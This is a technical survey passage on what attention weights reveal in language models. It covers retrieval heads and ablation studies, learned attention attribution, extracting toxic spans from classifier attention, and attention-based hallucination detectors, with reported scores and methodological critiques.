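An induction head continues a pattern, but answering a question about a long document requires something slightly different, because the question rarely repeats the words just before the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy the answer from wherever it appears in the document. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a short statement (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asking the model about it.

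A head earns credit for a needle token when two things happen at the same step: the model generates that token, and the head's largest weight falls on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is

number of needle tokens the head earned credit for / number of tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle placed at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Between 3 and 6% of heads qualified, and between 45 and 73% scored zero.

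The evidence so far is a correlation between a head's largest weight and the model's output. Wu and colleagues then disabled the heads and tested the models on new needles. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, a model without its retrieval heads still answered fluently, but it suggested going to the beach and no longer mentioned the needle's recommendation, a sandwich in Dolores Park.

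Disabling more heads changed the type of error. At first the model left out parts of the needle, apparently because weaker heads could still copy some of it, but with more heads disabled it invented an answer. In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%, and it clearly hurt step-by-step reasoning. It made little difference when the model answered without reasoning, presumably from what it had learned in training. This last result suggests that the model had lost access to its input rather than its general abilities.

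*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) repeated the removal experiment with texts of up to 4,096 tokens. In the language model OLMo-2, disabling 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while disabling 87 other heads, chosen at random, left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5, disabling 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy only to 0.58, and disabling random heads again caused no loss. Evidently, either other components of Qwen2.5 also retrieve the needle, or the score used to identify retrieval heads missed some of them.

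The effect also appears outside needle tests. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), models performed tasks with records of earlier attempts in the prompt. Disabling the top ten retrieval heads in one model and the top five in another removed much of the benefit of these records, but disabling random heads did not.

If retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, disabling them might do more damage than disabling random heads only because those layers matter more. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore drew its random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads. When models reasoned through a list, disabling the heads that retrieve the next item still hurt performance more than disabling the matched heads, at least when many heads were disabled. The difference was smaller and less consistent for a second group of heads, which seem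 to retrieve more broadly when the model answers without reasoning. But without reasoning, the models answered only 13 to 29% of questions correctly even before any heads were disabled, so their accuracy could not fall far.

A more basic objection is that models don't retrieve with a fixed set of heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copied from the needle at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads did so at a typical token, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once. The heads active at one token and the next overlapped by only 28% on average (the share of heads in either set that belong to both). The overlap with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores was 35%.

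At each step, Lin and colleagues then disabled only the heads that were copying at that step. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same average number of top-scoring or random heads. As they disabled more of the active heads, other heads, including several of the top 20, took over the copying, but accuracy still fell to zero.

This comparison somewhat favours the heads that Lin and colleagues chose. They ran each step once, saw which heads attended to the token the model was about to produce, and disabled those heads before running the step again. A fixed list can't adapt to the output like that, or remove more heads at the steps where more are active. But the selection is an advantage for testing whether attention shows relations. Disabling a head throughout a text removes everything it does, so disabling it only when it attends to the matching token comes much closer to testing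 that particular link.

Less research has examined why a retrieval head attends to the needle. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, and some pairs rotate faster with position than others. "Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?" cites a finding by Chiang and Yogatama that blocking the slowly rotating entries in retrieval heads harms question answering over long texts. This makes sense because slow entries change little with distance, so they can match distant content. Lin and colleagues also used the model's final vector to predict which heads were copying, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86. But the model computes that vector after the heads have acted, so the prediction doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

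### Learning which heads to trust

Most uses of attention start from a text and ask which parts of it influenced an answer. Averaging the weights over all heads gives a poor answer for some models, and picking out retrieval heads covers only literal copying. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead fit one coefficient to each head. Their method, AT2, scores a source s (a token or sentence of the prompt) for its influence on a generated statement:

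score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the source, averaged over the statement's tokens, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. An example with two heads and invented numbers shows the effect the coefficients can have.

| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Score with coefficients 2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Sentence B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

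The plain average ranks B first. If head 1 is the better guide to influence, the fitted score correctly ranks A first.

The coefficients come from interventions on the text. For each of 2,000 examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, by blocking all attention to them, and recorded how probable the original statement remained. They did this 32 times per example, which required 64,000 runs of the model. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the log-odds of the statement. Once the coefficients are fitted, scoring a new text requires no further removals.

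AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, using two measures: how far the statement's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and a gradient method. Its advantage over averaged attention was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging was quite inaccurate. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for every new text, which takes at least 32 extra runs per text, whereas AT2 takes less than half the time of one run. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

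This is good evidence that attention weights can predict influence, and it answers part of the 2019 criticism. It does not show that the influence passed through the heads with large coefficients, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sources rather than heads. A head could have a large coefficient because it attends to influential tokens, even if it passes on nothing the model uses. They also acknowledge that a sum over sources misses interactions, such as when two sentences each state the answer.

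Both measures, like the training, define influence as the effect of removal. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) argues that such measures tend to favour attribution methods built on removal, and finds that a measure that accounts for the model's prior knowledge ranks the methods quite differently. If a model has already learned that Paris is the capital of France, deleting the sentence that says so may not change its answer, even if the model copies that sentence when it is present.

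### When a weight is evidence of a relation

The removals gave clear results because they targeted particular heads, whose effects can be hidden in averages over heads. Dangal and Shakya measured how quickly average attention declines with distance in several small models, and found that the rate didn't predict how well a model could pick out a fact among similar ones. Yet in OLMo-2, removing 87 heads reduced retrieval from perfect to zero.

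It also helped that the researchers had defined the relation precisely enough for a program to check, which is possible for "the token after an earlier copy of this one" but not for "related words." Even then, the definition accurately describes a head only on the kind of text the researchers tested. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model qualified as an induction head on random tokens, but in a text that gave the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word that should come next in translation.

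Both matching and removal tests need a baseline. A head's attention should match a relation more often than a simple rule such as "pick the next word" does. BERT's direct-object heads easily beat that rule, but its compound-noun head does not. Removing the head should also do more damage than removing other heads, preferably ones from the same layers.

The intervention must also fit the claim. Removing a sentence from the prompt or removing a head tests only whether that sentence or head matters. To show that a model related two tokens and used the result, researchers have to block the connection between those tokens, as Khan, P and Shaik did in Laya, or at least disable the head when it links them. Even when a head has been shown to relate tokens, not every one of its weights is evidence of a relation. When Wu and colleagues' models invented an answer, the retrieval heads were mostly attending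 to the attention sink at the start of the text.

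## Abusive spans read directly from attention

Researchers have tested whether a classifier's largest attention weights fall on the abusive words in a comment. If they do, developers could avoid a lot of word-level annotation. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) estimates that marking the words costs about three times as much as labelling the comment.

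### The toxic-spans task

SemEval-2021 Task 5 (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) was a competition to find the words that make a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The organisers took 10,629 comments that most raters had judged toxic and asked up to seven new raters per comment to highlight the words responsible. A character counts as toxic if a majority of these new raters highlighted it. The comments average about 200 characters, and most of the toxic spans are single words such as "stupid" or "idiot".

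The score for a comment is F1, counted over characters instead of tokens. If S is the set of characters that a system marks and G is the set that the raters marked, then

F1 = 2 × |S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

If the raters marked nothing in a comment, the system scores 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 otherwise. We report the average score over all comments as a percentage.

In the 2022 version of the dataset, about 5,000 of the 11,000 comments have no toxic span, either because the raters disagreed or because the hostility lies in the whole message, as in a sarcastic remark about immigrants. Under the rule for empty comments, a program that never marked anything would therefore score roughly 45%.

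### Thresholding a classifier's attention

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained two classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM with an attention layer, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones using only labels for whole comments. They then ran each classifier on new comments and marked every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold. For BERT, they averaged the weights over the heads of the last layer. They tuned the threshold on comments with annotated spans, which is the only step that needs span labels.

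Suppose raters marked "silly goose" in the comment "Only a silly goose says that", a span of 11 characters including the space. Suppose also that the classifier's attention weights are 0.05 for "Only", 0.03 for "a", 0.48 for "silly", 0.14 for "goose", 0.08 for "says" and 0.22 for "that".

| Threshold | Words marked | Characters marked | Of these, correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | silly, goose, that | 14 | 10 | 0.80 |
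| 0.20 | silly, that | 9 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | silly | 5 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold also depends on the length of the comment, because the weights sum to 1. If another sentence followed and received half the attention, the weight on "silly" would drop to 0.24, and a threshold of 0.30 would no longer mark it.

The next table compares thresholded attention with models trained on annotated spans. The scores are averages over five random splits of the data.

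| Method | Trained on annotated spans | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, a BERT variant pretrained to predict spans | yes | 63.0 |
| BERT | yes | 59.7 |
| Convolutional network | yes | 59.3 |
| BiLSTM | yes | 58.9 |
| BiLSTM, thresholded attention | no | 57.7 |
| BERT, thresholded attention | no | 49.1 |
| Marking every word seen in a training span | yes | 41.0 |
| Marking random words | no | 7.3 |

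The BiLSTM's attention found abusive spans almost as well as a BiLSTM trained on the spans themselves. Training the classifier on 80,000 more comments raised the attention method's score to 58.8, which practically closed the gap. Pavlopoulos and colleagues call the method surprisingly promising, which seems fair for the BiLSTM.

BERT's attention adds little to span detection. It scored 49.1, compared with about 45 for never marking anything. Random words scored only 7.3, but this is a weak baseline because nearly half the comments have no abusive span, and random marking scores almost nothing on those since it rarely leaves a comment empty. Yet BERT was the better classifier, with an AUROC of 96.1% against 90.9% for the BiLSTM. One likely reason its attention is less useful for finding spans is that the BiLSTM's classification has to pass through its single attention layer, whereas BERT can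 gather the evidence in any of 12 layers and may have finished before the last one.

Attention did worse in the competition itself. The data were split differently, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table, but two teams that thresholded the attention of an LSTM classifier scored 49.7 and 50.1. The team that scored 49.7 had also used Mohankumar's method for keeping hidden states distinct, which is supposed to make attention more faithful. Other teams extracted spans from whole-comment classifiers with attribution methods instead of attention. LIME scored about 59 with two simple classifiers, and SHAP, a related method, scored 59.9 with BERT. Attribution isn't always better, since deleting words from an LSTM's input and measuring the effect scored only 38.3.

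All of these scores were below 65.0, the score of a word list that one team compiled from words that often appear inside annotated spans and rarely outside them. The best team, which trained several BERT models on the spans, scored 70.8. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) suggests that word lists also find more of the explicitly toxic words than language models do when the comments come from a new source.

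### Nothing left to correct the weights

The dispute over what attention shows matters most here, because no later training step can correct for a misleading weight. Only the threshold can still be adjusted, and adjusting it doesn't change how the words rank by weight. In the example, "that" has a larger weight than "goose", so no threshold will mark "goose" without also marking "that".

Reading abusive spans from attention therefore works only if the classifier relies on the words that annotators would mark and its largest attention weights fall on the words it relies on. We can't tell from a low F1 which condition failed.

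### Training attention on human highlights

If the weights fall on the wrong words, a developer can train them to fall on the right ones. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) did this with about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If they labelled it hateful or offensive, they also highlighted the words that justified the label. Posts averaged 23 words, of which annotators highlighted between five and six on average.

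Mathew and colleagues averaged the highlights for each post and converted them with a softmax into target weights that sum to 1. For normal posts, the target was equal weights. They then trained the classifier to minimise

classification loss + λ × attention loss

where the attention loss is the cross-entropy between the model's weights and the target, and λ sets how much it counts. In BERT, they supervised the weights of the classification token in the last layer.

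They measured plausibility by comparing the weights with the highlights. Token F1 scores the words selected, and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, scores how well the weights rank highlighted words above the others. They measured faithfulness by taking the five top-ranked words, r, and changing the post x:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

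Here p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Suppose the model gives a post a 0.90 probability of being offensive. If the probability falls to 0.40 without the five words, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If it is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Sufficiency is negative when the probability is higher with only those words than with the whole post.

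The table gives scores for a recurrent network and for BERT, each with and without supervised attention. It also gives each model's scores when LIME ranks the words.

| Model | Ranking | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, supervised | attention | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
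| Recurrent, supervised | LIME | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | attention | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, supervised | attention | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, supervised | LIME | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

In the recurrent network, supervision made the weights agree much better with human highlights, but it did not make them more faithful. Comprehensiveness stayed almost the same and sufficiency got worse. In BERT, supervision made all four attention scores worse, including agreement with the highlights used for training. Mathew and colleagues chose λ for the best classification, so another value might have given better explanations. They report that raising λ improved plausibility and sufficiency but reduced comprehensiveness.

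The comparison with LIME is more informative, because both rankings describe the same model. Before supervision, BERT's attention and LIME had nearly the same comprehensiveness (0.447 and 0.436). Afterwards, LIME's rose to 0.500 and attention's fell to 0.424. The supervised model evidently relied on some words that LIME ranked higher than attention did. The gap also widened in the recurrent network, though by less.

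### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later methods have made attention agree with the highlights much more closely. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised a single head in layer 8 of BERT, and only on offensive and hateful posts. Token F1 rose to 0.651. Sufficiency improved to −0.013, but comprehensiveness was 0.417, below the 0.447 of unsupervised BERT, so the results only half support their claim that the explanations are more faithful. The baseline scores also match those published in 2020 almost exactly, so they probably don't come from a new run under the same conditions.

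The method worked about equally well for every head tried in layers 6 to 11, and classification hardly changed whatever the weight on the attention loss. This suggests that the head had learned to reproduce the annotators' highlights, and that the classification depended little on its attention weights. In one example that fits this reading, the supervised head gave more than 99% of its attention to a reclaimed slur in a harmless post, but the model still correctly classified the post as inoffensive.

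They also tested Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians. The supervised head had a token F1 of 0.745 and a comprehensiveness of 0.454. LIME, applied to a classifier built on the same pretrained model, agreed less with the annotators (token F1 0.670) but had twice the comprehensiveness (0.909). The two classifiers were trained separately, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in comprehensiveness is very large.

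*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of training on HateXplain. Some keep the disagreement between annotators, so that a word only one of three annotators highlighted gets a smaller target than a word all three highlighted. One of these methods had the best token F1, 0.681, with a comprehensiveness of 0.406. The method with the best comprehensiveness, 0.479, had a token F1 of only 0.504.

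Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between token F1 and comprehensiveness is only 0.15. The correlation between token F1 and sufficiency is −0.85. Lower sufficiency is better, so methods that agreed better with humans usually picked words that were enough for the prediction. But this result depends on the measure of faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues also used soft versions of both measures, which disturb every word according to its weight instead of removing a fixed set. On these, methods with a better AUPRC tended to do worse on both comprehensiveness (−0.42) and sufficiency (0.44). These correlations are rough because they come from ten related methods and one random seed, but they don't support the idea that better agreement with humans generally brings better faithfulness.

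The 2020 scores for agreement with humans are therefore out of date, but the scores for comprehensiveness have barely changed. Only one of the ten methods scored higher than the 0.447 of BERT's unsupervised attention. The basic method has not changed much either, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still averages the annotators' highlights into a target for attention. Even the 2026 comparison uses BERT-sized models, so we can infer little from it about larger ones.

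### Whether agreement with annotators is enough

A span marker doesn't need to be faithful if its purpose is to help a moderator find the insult in a long comment. She needs the right words highlighted, whether or not those words influenced the classifier. F1 against the annotators is the right test for this purpose, though an imperfect one, because the annotators often disagree. On HateXplain, their agreement about which words to highlight is 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

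But if only agreement with annotators counts, there is no special reason to use attention rather than another way of marking words. In the 2021 competition, it scored about 15 points lower than a word list. Supervised attention agrees better with annotators, but training it takes thousands of posts with annotated spans, which a developer could use to train an ordinary span detector instead. Thresholding an unsupervised classifier is most useful where nobody has annotated spans or compiled a good word list, as in many smaller languages.

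The reply fails when moderators use the highlights to check the classifier. The toxic-spans task was originally meant partly for this use, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues hoped highlights would help moderators approve or reject a system's decisions. Classifiers sometimes flag comments merely for mentioning a group that is often attacked. Suppose one flags "My Muslim neighbour is a silly goose" because of the word "Muslim". A head trained on human highlights would probably mark "silly goose", and the moderator would approve the decision without seeing what caused it.

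## Attention features for marking hallucinated spans

With annotated spans, a developer can train a classifier on the attention weights instead of relying on the largest weights to fall on the right words. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a very simple classifier can detect contextual hallucinations this way, meaning statements that the text given to the model does not support.

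### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues suspected that a model is more likely to invent something when it attends mainly to its own earlier output. For each head and each generated token, they computed the lookback ratio,

r = Aₚ / (Aₚ + Aₒ)

where Aₚ is the average weight on a token of the prompt and Aₒ is the average weight on a token of the earlier output. The weights come from the position just before the generated token, because that is where the model produces it, as *LEMON* (2026) explains in its account of the method.

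A ratio of 0.5 means the average prompt token receives as much attention as the average output token. The table gives three invented cases, all with a 400-token prompt.

| Attention to prompt | Attention to earlier output | Earlier output tokens | Aₚ | Aₒ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.0015 | 0.0200 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.49 |

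The head in the first two rows divides its attention the same way in both, but its ratio almost quadruples as the output grows, so token position can be a confounder. If all 0.95 in the last row went to an attention sink at the start of the prompt, that head would have the highest ratio in the table while taking nothing from the source. A high ratio therefore does not show that a head is using the source, and the classifier has to learn from examples which heads have informative ratios.

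Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios for each token. The detector averages each ratio over a window of consecutive tokens, usually eight, and passes the averages to a logistic regression:

p = σ(b + Σₕ wₕ r̄ₕ)

Here r̄ₕ is the average ratio of head h, and p is the estimated probability that the window is hallucinated. Training sets the constant b and one coefficient wₕ per head, which may be positive or negative. Training used between 1,000 and 2,000 annotated examples.

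Chuang and colleagues found this classifier as effective as a detector that used the model's entire hidden states, and as an entailment model, which judges whether the output follows from the source. It also transferred between tasks, with an AUROC of 0.661 when trained on question answering and tested on summaries, and 0.660 in the opposite direction. The entailment model scored 0.530 and 0.649, respectively. A detector with an AUROC of 0.66 is useful but far from reliable. The classifier also worked on a second model after the researchers mapped the attention heads of one model to those of the other.

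Chuang and colleagues then used the classifier to reduce hallucination. The model generates eight candidates for the next chunk of text, and the classifier picks the one that looks best supported. This can't help when all eight are wrong. It also doesn't test whether low attention to the prompt causes hallucination, since the classifier could pick good candidates just as well if low attention were only a symptom. Testing for causation would require changing the attention itself, which they suggest as future work.

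### Attention to the passage alone

The prompt contains instructions and a question as well as the source passage, but in *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) measured only the attention to the passage. Their simplest variant adds up each head's weights on the passage. Another takes the entropy of these weights, which is high when the head spreads its attention widely. The remaining two measure how closely a head's weights resemble those of the other heads in its layer.

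Adding up the weights creates a different problem with length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, the lookback ratio stays at 0.5 however long the output gets, but the total share on a 400-token passage falls from 0.95 after 20 output tokens to 0.80 after 100. Matys and colleagues therefore give the classifier an extra feature, the passage's share of the total length, so it can allow for the decline.

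Matys and colleagues also differ from Lookback Lens in which weights they assign to a token. Lookback Lens uses the weights from the step that produces the token. These are the same whichever token the model chooses, so they cannot reflect the choice. Matys and colleagues use the weights from the following step, when the token is part of the model's input. Both choices are defensible. The weights from the first step describe the situation in which the model made the error, while those from the following step describe how the model processes the error once it is in the text.

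The next table compares their simplest variant with a retrained Lookback Lens on text from Llama-2-7B. The figures are AUROC over windows of eight tokens.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | AggTruth, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (Natural Questions) | Questions (HotPotQA) | 0.752 | 0.723 |
| Questions (Natural Questions) | Summaries (XSum) | 0.643 | 0.670 |
| Questions (Natural Questions) | Summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.681 | 0.710 |
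| Summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Summaries (XSum) | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Questions (HotPotQA) | 0.523 | 0.724 |
| Summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Questions (Natural Questions) | 0.521 | 0.660 |

The two methods perform similarly except when a detector trained on summaries is tested on answers to questions, where Lookback Lens does hardly better than guessing. Matys and colleagues suggest that including the whole prompt makes a detector less robust to changes in the input. This result fits their suggestion, because summarization and question answering use quite different prompts. But the original study reported 0.660 for the same direction of transfer, so the outcome evidently depends on details of the data as well as on the features.

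GPT-4o supplied the labels in this comparison. A human expert checked 75 samples and agreed with it reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The windows are also a coarse way to mark spans. They advance one token at a time, and a window counts as hallucinated if any of its eight tokens is. A single hallucinated token in the middle of an answer therefore makes eight windows positive, and a detector can score well without identifying which token it is.

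### Three features per head

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, built a detector that labels every token. The formulas and scores here come from their April 2025 preprint, *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*.

Their attention maps come from a reader model, which they run over text written by another model. They give the reader the original prompt, the source and the finished output, and record its attention. They train only the detector and keep the reader's parameters fixed. Because the method doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, it can be used on text from companies that keep those internals private.

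Lookback Lens measures attention to the prompt, while Ogasa and Arase use only the attention between output tokens. They assume that this attention is balanced in text without hallucinations and becomes irregular when the model hallucinates. They describe each token by three numbers per head.

Average incoming attention measures how much weight a token receives from itself and the tokens after it. The plain average would be misleading, because a token near the start of a text divides its attention among few tokens and one near the end among many. With equal weights, the token at position i would give 1/i to each. Ogasa and Arase therefore multiply each weight by i before averaging:

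α′ᵢⱼ = i · αᵢⱼ

μⱼ = (1 / (T − j + 1)) · Σᵢ α′ᵢⱼ

The sum runs from i = j to the last token, T. A value of 1 means that token j receives as much attention as it would if every token spread its attention equally. The table shows an invented attention map for the four output tokens "opened in central Oslo" and omits the prompt for simplicity.

| Attending token | opened | in | central | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
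| opened | 1 | | | |
| in | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| central | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Oslo | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Plain average received | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Corrected average received | 1.55 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the plain average, "central" receives about a third as much attention as "opened". After the correction, it receives more than half as much, and nearly an equal share.

The correction is exact only when all the attention stays within the output, but in practice the reader also attends to the prompt. If it spreads its attention equally over a 400-token prompt and the output so far, the tenth output token gives each token a weight of 1/410, which the correction turns into 0.02, and the hundredth gives 1/500, which becomes 0.20. The corrected values therefore rise towards the end of the text, whether or not it contains hallucinations, unless the weights are first rescaled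 to sum to 1 over the output. The preprint does not mention this rescaling.

Outgoing entropy measures how widely a token spreads its own attention:

γᵢ = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ / log i

Dividing the entropy by log i, its largest possible value, gives a number between 0 (all the weight on one token) and 1 (equal weights). For "Oslo" it is 0.84. Ogasa and Arase argue that when a model generates a token with narrow attention, it may have overlooked something important. However, the row for "Oslo" contains the model's attention after it has read "Oslo", as it predicts the next token. Matys and colleagues chose this step deliberately.

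Narrow attention is also not a general sign of error. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) found that attention entropy for correct answers was consistently higher when the prompt included retrieved documents than when it didn't. This difference reflects the contents of the prompt rather than whether the answers were correct.

Incoming entropy is meant to measure whether a token receives attention from many tokens or only a few. Ogasa and Arase suggest that a hallucinated phrase may consist of tokens that attend strongly to one another but receive little attention from the rest of the text. Such concentrated attention would have low entropy, yet in their illustration they treat high entropy as the sign of hallucination. This inconsistency doesn't harm the detector, because it learns from the labels whether high or low values indicate hallucination.

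The preprint's formula for the entropy of the attention that token j receives has a problem that could matter more. The weights in the token's column of the map should be rescaled to sum to 1, but the formula divides each weight by the total of its row. In the example, rescaling the columns gives an incoming entropy of 0.98 for "opened" and 0.92 for "central", while the preprint's formula gives 0.65 and 0.99, which reverses their order. Dividing by the row total also cancels the position correction, which multiplies every weight in a row by the same number. The mistake may be only in the notation, not in the detector's code. If the code does follow the formula, the feature may still help to predict hallucinations, but it does not measure how diverse the incoming attention is.

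### From features to spans

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and using it as the reader gives 3,072 numbers for each token. A linear layer compresses these numbers, and a small transformer then processes the whole sequence, so a token's label can depend on its neighbours' features and on its position.

The last step is a conditional random field, which scores complete sequences of labels instead of labelling each token separately. A sequence's score is the sum of how well each label fits its token and how plausible each pair of neighbouring labels is. Because hallucinations usually cover several tokens in a row, the field learns to give higher scores to unbroken spans.

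In one of the preprint's summaries, admission to American national parks is free "on April 18-19 and 25-26", but in the source it is free on one Saturday and Sunday only. Suppose that the detector gives "April", "18-19", "and" and "25-26" scores of 1.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 1.8 for being hallucinated. Each counts as one token, and the score for being sound is 0. If the tokens were judged separately, "and" would be left unmarked and would split the span. Now suppose that each pair of neighbours with the same label adds 0.5 to the total. Marking all four tokens scores 4.1 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.6, and leaving out "and" scores 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0, so the field marks the whole phrase. These numbers are invented, but the real detector also marked the whole phrase except "on". A fine-tuned language model detected no errors in the summary.

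The detector needs the complete output before it can start, because a token's incoming attention depends on all the tokens after it. Unlike Lookback Lens, it therefore can't steer a model during generation.

### Results on RAGTruth

Ogasa and Arase trained and tested the detector on RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 responses that Niu and colleagues published in 2024. Six language models wrote the responses, including GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. The models answered questions using three passages per question, summarised news articles, or wrote short descriptions of local businesses from structured data (data-to-text). Human annotators marked the hallucinated spans.

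Nearly 70% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries. But hallucinated tokens are rare in all three. In the test data, they make up 5.0% of the tokens in answers, 4.1% in descriptions and 2.9% in summaries.

The main baseline was the reader model itself, fine-tuned to output the positions of hallucinated spans. The table gives token-level F1 as a percentage. The last row follows from the token counts.

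| Model | Method | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Three features, raw weights | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Three features, norm-weighted | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lookback Lens, windows of eight | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three features, raw weights | 50.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three features, norm-weighted | 48.7 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
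| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 58.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lookback Lens, windows of eight | 11.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| – | Marking every token | 9.6 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

Ogasa and Arase conclude that their method outperforms the alternatives on data-to-text and summaries, where the source is longer. With Llama, this is clearly true of data-to-text, where the method leads fine-tuning by almost five points. With Qwen, the best attention variant leads by 0.5 points on data-to-text and 1.1 on summaries, but fine-tuning leads by eight on questions. Overall, a small detector trained on attention features roughly matches a fine-tuned model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, except on questions. This is a surprisingly good result, given that the features contain no direct information about which words are in the text.

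All the methods worked better on texts with a larger share of hallucinated tokens. With Llama and raw weights, F1 on questions rose from 27.7 in the texts with the smallest share to 59.4 in those with the largest. In summaries with the smallest share, the attention detector and the fine-tuned model both scored zero. These results suggest that neither method would find a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, which is perhaps the error a human editor is most likely to miss.

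On data-to-text and summaries, Lookback Lens scored worse than a program that marks every token, because it marked almost nothing. Ogasa and Arase found that it had fit the majority class. These scores are weak evidence against the lookback ratio, because a logistic regression trained on data with 3 to 5% positive tokens will rarely assign any token a probability above 0.5, even if it ranks the tokens quite well. Matys and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the rarer class more weight in training. Lowering the threshold might also have helped, and an AUROC would have shown whether the ranking was any good.

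The comparison also changes both the features and the classifier. The newer detector uses a transformer and a conditional random field, while Lookback Lens uses a single linear formula. Testing lookback ratios alone in the larger classifier would show which change matters. Ogasa and Arase tried combining both sets of features and saw no improvement. This suggests that the ratios add nothing to the newer detector's features, but it doesn't show how the ratios would do alone.

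Average incoming attention accounts for most of the performance on the longer inputs. Used alone with Llama and raw weights, it scored 54.2 on data-to-text and 40.5 on summaries, one or two points below the full set. The two entropy features mattered much more on questions when attention was norm-weighted, where adding them raised F1 from 45.9 to 55.6.

### Raw against norm-weighted attention

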